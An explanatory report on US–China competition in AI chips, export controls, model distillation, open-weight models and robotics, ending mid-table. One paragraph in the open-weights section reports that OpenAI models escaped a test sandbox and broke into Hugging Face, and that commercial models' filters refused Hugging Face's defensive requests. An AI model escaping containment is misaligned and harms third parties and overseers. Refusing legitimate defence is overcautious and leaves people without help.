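# US–China Competition in Advanced Technology and Its Effects on AI Governance

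## What are the United States and China competing over, and why does it matter for AI governance?

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and its two leading artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Since the mid-2010s, their governments have competed for the lead in AI, robotics, energy, genomics and aviation, using subsidies, tariffs, research funding and export controls. Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad, or to give foreigners access to them, without a government licence.

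The competition affects AI governance, which is the set of laws, company rules, standards and international agreements that determine how people build, test and use AI. Companies in these two countries make most frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Rules that leave out either country therefore miss many of the most important models.

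### Why some industries count as strategic

Governments care more about which country makes their chips and jet engines than about which makes their garden furniture, partly for military reasons. Chips and jet engines are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so a company that sells jet engines to airlines also maintains skills that an air force needs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2024), a Washington think tank, groups defence production, dual-use goods and the industries that supply both as "national power industries". It argues that if American firms in these sectors weaken or fail, China gains leverage over the United States.

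That leverage often comes from controlling a chokepoint, an input that so few suppliers can provide that whoever controls it can halt production elsewhere. Each country controls some chokepoints. *Tech Edge* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the United States controls 90 per cent of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. China processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics.

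Productivity is the least dramatic reason for the competition, but it may be the most important. Some technologies can raise output in industries far from their own, but only if companies across the economy put them to everyday use. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that if China pulled far ahead in AI, the efficiency gains would help its companies dominate electric vehicles, telecommunications and manufacturing equipment, largely at American firms' expense.

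The five fields stand as follows.

- AI: American companies lead in chip design and in generative models, though Brookings regards a lead of mere months as a dead heat.
- Robotics: China has more than two million robots in its factories, which gives it a large base for physical AI (also called embodied AI), the kind that perceives and acts in the material world through machines.
- Energy: data centres need electricity, and China is adding supply quickly. Its new wind capacity in 2025 was triple that of all other countries together, Brookings notes.
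- Genomics: the reading and editing of DNA serves medicine, farming and potentially weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026) lists biotechnology among the gaps that Beijing's current five-year plan aims to close.
- Aviation: Chinese state firms have developed a single-aisle airliner, the C919, with Western suppliers, but China still has no certified commercial jet engine of its own in flight.

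### How the rivalry developed

On 8 May 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Made in China 2025, the first ten-year stage of a plan to lead world manufacturing by 2049. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the State Council described Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" and heavily reliant on foreign countries for core technology. It picked ten sectors and, according to the Congressional Research Service, set targets for Chinese firms' share of the home market, to be reached between 2025 and 2030: 70 per cent for industrial robots, 80 per cent for electric vehicles and batteries, and more than 90 per cent for basic materials.

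China's results have been uneven. It made about 29 per cent of the world's manufactured output in 2023, against about 16 per cent for the United States. It leads in solar panels, electric vehicles and drones but still lags in advanced logic chips and aerospace. The United States has objected to China's methods as much as its goals, above all to forced technology transfer, theft of intellectual property and state-funded purchases of foreign firms.

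The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan followed in July 2017. The plan, as translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), describes AI as a "strategic technology". It set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. The plan acknowledges weaknesses, including in high-end chips. It also lists dangers, including lost jobs and lost privacy, and calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

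How aggressive was this? CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Centre on Regulation in Europe with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, reads the goals for 2020 and 2025 as catching up and the goal for 2030 as a bid to lead. It also suggests that American policymakers took China's long-range targets "both literally and seriously", and so perhaps pushed China into a race. The main steps since then:

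- 2018: President Donald Trump, in his first term, puts tariffs on most imports from China, and Beijing drops the name Made in China 2025, though Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* traces the same aims under other names.
- October 2022: President Joe Biden's administration restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- 2024: officials of the two countries hold a formal dialogue on AI.
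- Early 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a chatbot that the investor Marc Andreessen calls "AI's Sputnik moment".
- Spring 2025: Washington bans exports to China of one more Nvidia chip, the H20, and Beijing answers American controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts.
- July 2025: the second Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
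- August 2025: the State Council launches the AI+ Initiative, which moves the emphasis from inventing AI to its diffusion through the economy.
- End of 2025: the two governments have negotiated many of the year's restrictions away and reached what CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes as "a fragile détente".
- May 2026: Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, meet in Beijing, and their governments announce a new dialogue on AI.
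- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet again, in Washington.

Hardware dominates this list because governments can stop chips at a port, while models cross borders more easily. The AI+ Initiative favours an open-source AI ecosystem, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can also benefit from a competitor's closed model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

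### Who makes the rules in the United States

Congress has passed no major AI law, though by September 2026 its members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Much of the debate is over whether states may act in the meantime. In 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

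Presidents have filled the gap with executive orders, which a successor can cancel. Biden issued one in October 2023 that prioritized safety, civil rights and workers' rights, and Trump revoked it in 2025. CERRE interprets the Action Plan from later that year as more than deregulation. In its view, the federal government now intends to steer the whole chain from power supply through chips to models in the name of beating China, which brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

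The states have been more active. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Texas bans certain harmful uses of AI. Colorado went furthest, requiring risk management and impact assessments for AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions, but it removed those requirements in May 2026 after pressure from industry and the federal government. Companies also have their own safety frameworks, which set out what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish them.

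In US government documents, "superintelligence" may now just mean AI. The word ordinarily means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, and nobody has shown that such a system exists. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), refers to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so it would include a program that forecasts electricity demand.

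The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on federal websites. A federal announcement about "Super Intelligence" is therefore usually about AI in general.

### Who makes the rules in China

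The Communist Party holds political power in China, and its commissions rank above the ministries. Below the commissions, the State Council issues the major development plans, and ministries and agencies of similar rank write almost all the binding rules. In his short guide to these bodies, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the researcher Matt Sheehan warns that outsiders can only partly see their fights over authority.

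The chief regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The CAC was marginal when the Ministry of Science and Technology led the 2017 plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It has since led on rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and it requires developers to register models and test them before release. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, began coordinating AI policy after ChatGPT appeared and now runs the AI+ Initiative. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the rules. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the May 2026 policy on agents (programs that carry out tasks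 on a user's behalf), which all three bodies signed.

Observers disagree about how much of this is safety policy. CERRE, working mainly from the national plans, concludes that Beijing treats risk regulation as secondary. Sheehan looks at the regulators and finds their focus changing. For most of the past five years, the CAC's tests served "content security", which meant keeping politically unwelcome material out of chatbots. Over roughly the last two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. The two accounts are compatible, since a standards committee can work full-time on an issue that a five-year plan ranks low. The question is also harder to settle because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", according to a translator's note in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing"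 Special Initiative*. The word appears in the title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version, dated September 2026, is listed in the zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents.

### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer or government commits, and the delay it accepts, to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. California's SB 53 gives a fair idea of what this involves. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish policies on risk assessment, risk mitigation, deployment decisions, cybersecurity and serious incidents, among other things.

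Risk assessment takes researchers and chips that could have gone into the next model. Mitigation can make a product less useful or slower to build. Careful deployment decisions may mean holding back a finished model while a competitor sells its own, and good cybersecurity makes daily work less convenient for the company's engineers. SB 53 sets no minimum for any of these measures. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required more, including a way to shut a model down and impact assessments with outside audits. The governor vetoed it out of concern for innovation.

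Governments also spend money, mainly on institutes that test models. Chinese developers pay for registration and testing before release, but part of that effort goes into political censorship, so a total for Chinese "安全" (safety or security) spending would overstate what China spends on preventing accidents and misuse.

### How rivalry could change spending and agreement

Rivalry might reduce safety investment through a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others might lower theirs. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what they believe they are competing for.

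Many people in Washington believe the United States and China are in a race that one of them will win by reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people, or superintelligence. In this race narrative, the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, so a few months' delay for testing could lose the whole contest. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) disputes a related belief, that America can "lock in" its lead permanently. Brookings wants America to compete hard but sees no finish line. It expects AI development to continue for decades and thinks the United States can prosper without being the uncontested leader, as long as it does not fall far behind. If that is right, the United States can accept a few months' delay for testing.

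Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review essay, written in mid-2025, uses this warning to criticize him because he has since become a leading advocate of staying ahead of China. But the two positions are compatible if one thinks that a secure lead gives more time for caution. Rivalry can even increase some safety spending, because a company that fears Chinese espionage has good reason to guard its models.

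The competition also affects what the two governments can agree on. The Cairo Review essay argues that no worldwide safety rules can work without China, and that American attempts to slow China's AI industry will keep such rules from emerging. The May 2026 decision to open a dialogue shows that controls and talks can coexist, though a dialogue is far from a set of rules. Sheehan expects few commitments of the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too." He thinks domestic measures matter more for now, but that the two sides can still usefully warn each other of risks and compare testing methods.

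Anything more binding would need verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement, and that involves letting a rival look at something valuable. Experts who do not officially represent their governments can do some of the groundwork in talks called Track 2 dialogues. The two governments also differ over where to negotiate. CERRE finds that the United States will cooperate only on its own priorities, which are driven by its rivalry with China, while China prefers a system under the United Nations. China is also building its own institution. On 6 November 2026, its legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

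AI is also only one of the issues the two countries are negotiating. CNAS reports that in 2025 the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce.

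## Who is ahead in AI, and what have the chip controls done?

The United States is ahead of China in AI, by a wide margin in computing power and by some months in the quality of its best models. In everyday use, the two countries' best models are hard to tell apart, and Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. The American advantage in computing power is partly due to export controls, which Washington has tightened, loosened and tightened again since 2022.

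### Chips, data centres, models and applications

The most thorough comparison is an August 2026 study by Rhodium Group, which splits digital technology into eight layers and scores each side mainly on market share. It compares China with what it calls the "G7+", a bloc of the United States and partners such as Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the EU. Treating these countries as a bloc is reasonable for chips, since no country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and most of the memory comes from South Korean firms. Rhodium rates the bloc dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and applications. It rates the two sides level in models, and China ahead in raw materials, energy and connected devices.

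| Layer | United States (or partner, where named) | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip-making capacity | TSMC (Taiwan): more than 11 times China's, on finer processes | Huawei and SMIC, at 7 nanometres |
| Share of world AI computing capacity, April 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Data-centre spending by AI firms, 2025 | 10 | 1 |
| Notable models released, 2025 | 45 | 31 |
| Share of model downloads on Hugging Face, 2025 | 31% | 41% |
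| Apps in the world's top 20 AI apps, June 2026 | 8, with over 1.4 billion monthly users | 11, with about 1.3 billion |

The spending ratio was only five to one in 2022 and 2023, so the hardware gap is growing. China's own chips will not close it soon. Rhodium estimates that Chinese factories could make enough processors for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027 on pessimistic assumptions, and more than 6 million on optimistic ones. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025, and each does more work than an Ascend chip for the same electricity, though China has plenty of electricity.

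A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85 per cent of that market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. US controls now forbid the sale of this memory to China. The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to mass-produce its own version in 2026 but has yet to show it can. The estimated 6 million chips could not be finished without this memory.

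The two countries are much closer in applications, and which one leads depends on the survey. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three. In one from July 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. McKinsey found the two regions level in March 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese, although China's larger population meant it still had about 2.6 times as many users. These surveys count different things (companies, respondents, people), so they do not really contradict each other, but they give little support to the common belief that China is already ahead in diffusion.

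### Why "months behind" depends on the measure

The gap between American and Chinese models is usually measured by how long a Chinese developer takes to match a leading American model's score. Rhodium does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one number. Since 2023, every model that set a new high on the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 3 to 14 months. American models still led in November 2026, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

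The range of 3 to 14 months for the gap between American and Chinese models partly reflects when the gap is measured. It widens when an American company launches a model and narrows when a Chinese company does, so anyone who wants a small or large figure can get one by choosing the date. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the gap at up to nine months, which is within the normal range of the past three years.

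Many buyers do not need the best model. Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are nearly as good, and companies increasingly use these for routine work and keep expensive American models for difficult tasks, which can cut the cost of running AI by up to 90 per cent. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending, partly by making Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers. Rhodium rates the two countries as level on models, despite the American lead on tests, because it also counts adoption. Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded more than 1.4 billion times in 2025, compared with 544 million for Meta's, which came second.

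In computer security, by contrast, a lead of a few months can matter a great deal. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Until Chinese developers have something similar, American users of Mythos can find flaws in Chinese systems that the Chinese cannot find and repair. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security firm 360, calls this "one-way transparency". In an August study, Rhodium expected China to have a comparable model within months.

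The scores also don't measure how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American chips and American models. A company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia and trains on answers from Claude may be six months behind today, but could fall much further behind if it lost access to both. In November 2026 Washington and the American labs began trying to cut off that access.

### How the chip controls work

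The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters need a licence to send chips above certain limits to China. For most of the period since October 2022, BIS has reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless there is a special reason to approve.

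Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the limits. The Trump administration banned it anyway in spring 2025, then reversed itself in July, and in August agreed to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that he would also allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. The rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must show that:

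- sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers;
- total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised users out.

BIS presents these conditions as a way to keep China's computing power below America's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that China gets powerful chips it would not otherwise have and can use them to build better frontier models. A cap of one half is also generous. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to sell half a million to China.

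Oddly, under the rule a Chinese company can have its application considered on its merits if the chips are going to China, but it still faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Singapore.

Some buyers don't apply for permission and instead use smugglers, who order chips through a third country and ship them on. Rhodium lists smuggling among the ways Chinese developers have obtained computing power, but nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled. Renting computing power was easier than smuggling chips, and it was legal until recently.

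### Renting chips abroad, and the rule of 19 November 2026

In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing power over a network is not an export, because only the results cross a border. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that export controls barred anyone from shipping to China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report of one such arrangement, in which a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

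The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. BIS has meanwhile issued a rule that regulates the shipment of chips according to what their owner will do with them, so it does not have to treat the rental as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer over several buildings. The rule also applies if the owner of existing chips later turns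 them over to Chinese customers.

An H200 scores about 15,800, so 12 million units is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Large training clusters hold tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest product, but far too few to train a frontier model.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

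Early signs suggest that the rule is hurting Chinese AI developers. People familiar with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, told The Business Times that the company expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but has not done so, and the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. Asian data centres were meanwhile offering the capacity to American companies, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in the weeks after October.

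These reports depend on anonymous sources, and Chinese developers have some incentive to tell Washington that its controls are ruinous, or to give investors a reason for a model's delay. In the meantime, Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation works better when a developer collects the stronger model's reasoning steps as well as its answers. American labs routinely distil their own large models to make smaller ones. They object when a competitor distils their models, and their terms of use forbid it.

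In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies took billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies got round the labs' ban on Chinese users by going through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training bill is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They advise American labs to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers.

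The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique. Their boldest claim is that it is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy rather than a supplement, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is shaky because the scale shows only that the companies valued the data, not how good their models would have been without it. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny fraction, though a small amount of good data can matter a lot in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and write code. The dates are also puzzling. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released it in late September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. Later updates to V3 might explain some of this discrepancy.

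China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use to learn from one another, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had gone further and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This is quite plausible, but it does little to answer the complaint that Chinese companies used resellers to get into services that were closed to them, since anyone may download an open-weight model.

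Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which is based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, an unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, because Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own. For example, a technique in Kimi K3 reportedly makes training about 25 per cent more efficient for less than 2 per cent more computing. But distillation is not a trivial factor either, since one of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on better defences against it.

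### Do the controls buy time or speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Much of the case that the controls work comes from Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the United States comes mainly from computing power. He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions. Less computing power means fewer experiments, and researchers who want to run experiments go elsewhere. Alibaba and Zhipu have made similar complaints. If these companies are right, the controls have slowed them down, and some advocates of the controls hope to use the time gained to work on safety.

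Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese chip companies customers with no alternative, which no subsidy could have done. Rhodium's figures on chip-making equipment support this argument. Over seven quarters from mid-2024, the five leading foreign suppliers' sales in China shrank at about 3 per cent a year, while the top five Chinese suppliers' sales grew at 36 per cent. YMTC, a memory maker that Washington blacklisted in 2022, had 13 per cent of the world market for storage chips by early 2026. The shortage of computing power also encouraged Chinese developers to make their models cheap and open, which is why those models now have so many users abroad.

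But Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before October 2022, and made it the central aim of Made in China 2025. Foreign firms still supply about three quarters of China's chip-making equipment, and their recent decline followed explosive growth. Some of the Chinese gains also have other causes. CXMT's share of world capacity for ordinary memory rose from 10 to over 16 per cent after 2024, while its Korean and American competitors focused on high-bandwidth memory for AI.

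The two cases are compatible, since controls could slow China for five years and leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Deciding whether that is a good trade requires estimates of both effects, and a few developments would help:

- High-bandwidth memory. If CXMT produces it in volume by 2027, the controls will have bought less time than their supporters hoped.
- Release schedules. If Moonshot keeps releasing major models every six months after losing its overseas chips, computing was less of a constraint than its executives say. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the American labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time.
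- Purchases of the H200. Chinese companies that buy Huawei's chips when they could have Nvidia's have either become self-reliant or received an order from Beijing, and it would be useful to know which.
- Industries without controls. If Chinese suppliers gain ground just as quickly where Washington restricts nothing, the controls are probably not the cause.

Congress may tighten the chip controls through the MATCH Act, which it was considering for the annual defence bill. The act would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing advanced chip-making machines already in China. Without maintenance and spare parts, those machines would slowly fail. Beijing could retaliate by withholding minerals that equipment makers need.

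### Open weights and the limits of national rules

American companies have eagerly adopted Chinese models. Airbnb relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report in which they name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and call the trend a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs warn that removing the models later would take companies years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models.

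The chairs are worried about dependence on China, but open models from any country pose a more general problem for AI governance. A government can require a developer to test a model, make it refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. Users can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. If open Chinese models trail the American frontier by 3 to 14 months, an American rule that keeps some dangerous ability away from the public may work for only about that long.

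Strict safeguards can lead people to use open models instead. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models. Hugging Face asked commercial models for help, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to contain the attack. This was a good use of an open model, but an attacker could have run the same model.

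A model with trillions of parameters needs expensive hardware, so most amateurs will be unable to run the largest ones for a while. Chinese developers may also publish less. Open releases earn little money, and some companies already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. Rhodium thinks that Beijing, too, may become less keen on open weights as the models become more dangerous. American regulators would benefit from such a change, but they cannot order it.

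## Who is ahead in robotics, and what does that change for AI?

China is far ahead in making and installing robots, while the United States has a narrow lead in the AI models that control them. China's lead would matter a great deal for AI if working robots produced the data that better models need, but most of them probably don't yet.

### Counting factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories around the world installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59 per cent. The United States installed almost 38,500, overtaking Japan as the second-largest market. In 2024, China installed 295,000, or 54 per cent of the world total.

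The IFR defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves along three or more axes, which in practice usually means an arm. A small arm that places parts on circuit boards counts the same as one that lifts car bodies, and neither needs AI.

The installation figures also count robots by where they are installed, regardless of who made them. Chinese brands sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, 15 per cent more than the year before, but foreign suppliers' sales there grew by 27 per cent, so Chinese brands' share of their home market fell from 57 to 55 per cent. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reported that Chinese makers "continued to expand their presence", which is true of units sold but not of market share.

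A decade ago China imported nearly three quarters of its robots. In the CSIS study *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) see an early sign of Chinese innovation in the newer markets. Chinese firms supplied 80 per cent of the robots in food and drink and reportedly all of those in textiles, compared with 31 per cent in car making. The 2025 figures weaken this argument. Popa (2026) reports in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* that installations fell by 37 per cent in food and 92 per cent in textiles, while they rose by 38 per cent in car making. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues also warn that subsidies for buying robots give Chinese firms a reason to exaggerate their purchases.

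### Why robots per worker gives a different ranking

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) used to put China ahead of the United States in robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Its 2023 figures were 470 for China and 295 for the United States. Its 2024 figures are 166 for China, which ranks 22nd in the world, and 307 for the United States, which ranks eighth, according to the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. China's figure fell because the IFR changed the number of workers it divides by.

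The old figure assumed about 37 million Chinese manufacturing workers. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, traced this number to a category in China's statistical yearbook that leaves out private companies, which employ most of the country's factory workers. China's 2023 census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and 18 million self-employed. Dividing China's 1.76 million robots in 2023 by 105 million employees gives a density of 167 robots per 10,000 employees.

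That nearly matches the IFR's new figure of 166, but partly by coincidence. The IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had 2.03 million robots, so it implies about 122 million workers, probably including the self-employed. With 105 million workers, the 2024 density would be about 193. China is above the world average of 132 and well below the United States by either figure.

Robot density shows how automated a typical factory is. The total number of robots matters more to a robot maker because it determines how many machines the company can sell and how cheaply it can make them.

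### Humanoid robots

Analysts differ in their estimates of humanoid shipments, and many rely on companies' own figures. For 2025, TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports the research firm Omdia's estimate, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports Counterpoint's. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* gives a higher count than the one GDN Online reports from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm.

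| Period | Analyst | World total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | about 16,000 | 31% | 27% |
| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |

Chinese industry groups report far higher numbers. One alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). APP's *China's humanoid robot industry surges to commanding global lead* (2026) cites a report at Beijing's World Robot Conference that put the total above 40,000. Nobody disputes that Chinese makers lead, however. Smart Analytics Global gives them 97 per cent of the market. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production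 in 2025* cites Omdia's estimate that Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics, the best-known American makers, each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025.

Sales are still growing quickly. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, and that AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech made about three quarters of them.

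Few of these machines do factory work. In the first half of 2026, over 60 per cent went into entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Logistics took 5 per cent and manufacturing 13 per cent, or roughly 2,900 humanoids in six months. China installed about as many industrial robots every three days in 2025. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in parks and shops, according to Yicai's report on third-quarter shipments (2026). One AgiBot model demonstrates the tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. In many of the uses that companies showcase, a person controls the robot remotely.

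### The Special Competitive Studies Project's scorecard

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, has tried to combine such evidence into one assessment, *The Robot Deficit*, which concludes that China holds "a decisive lead" in robotics for advanced manufacturing.

| Category | Leader | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
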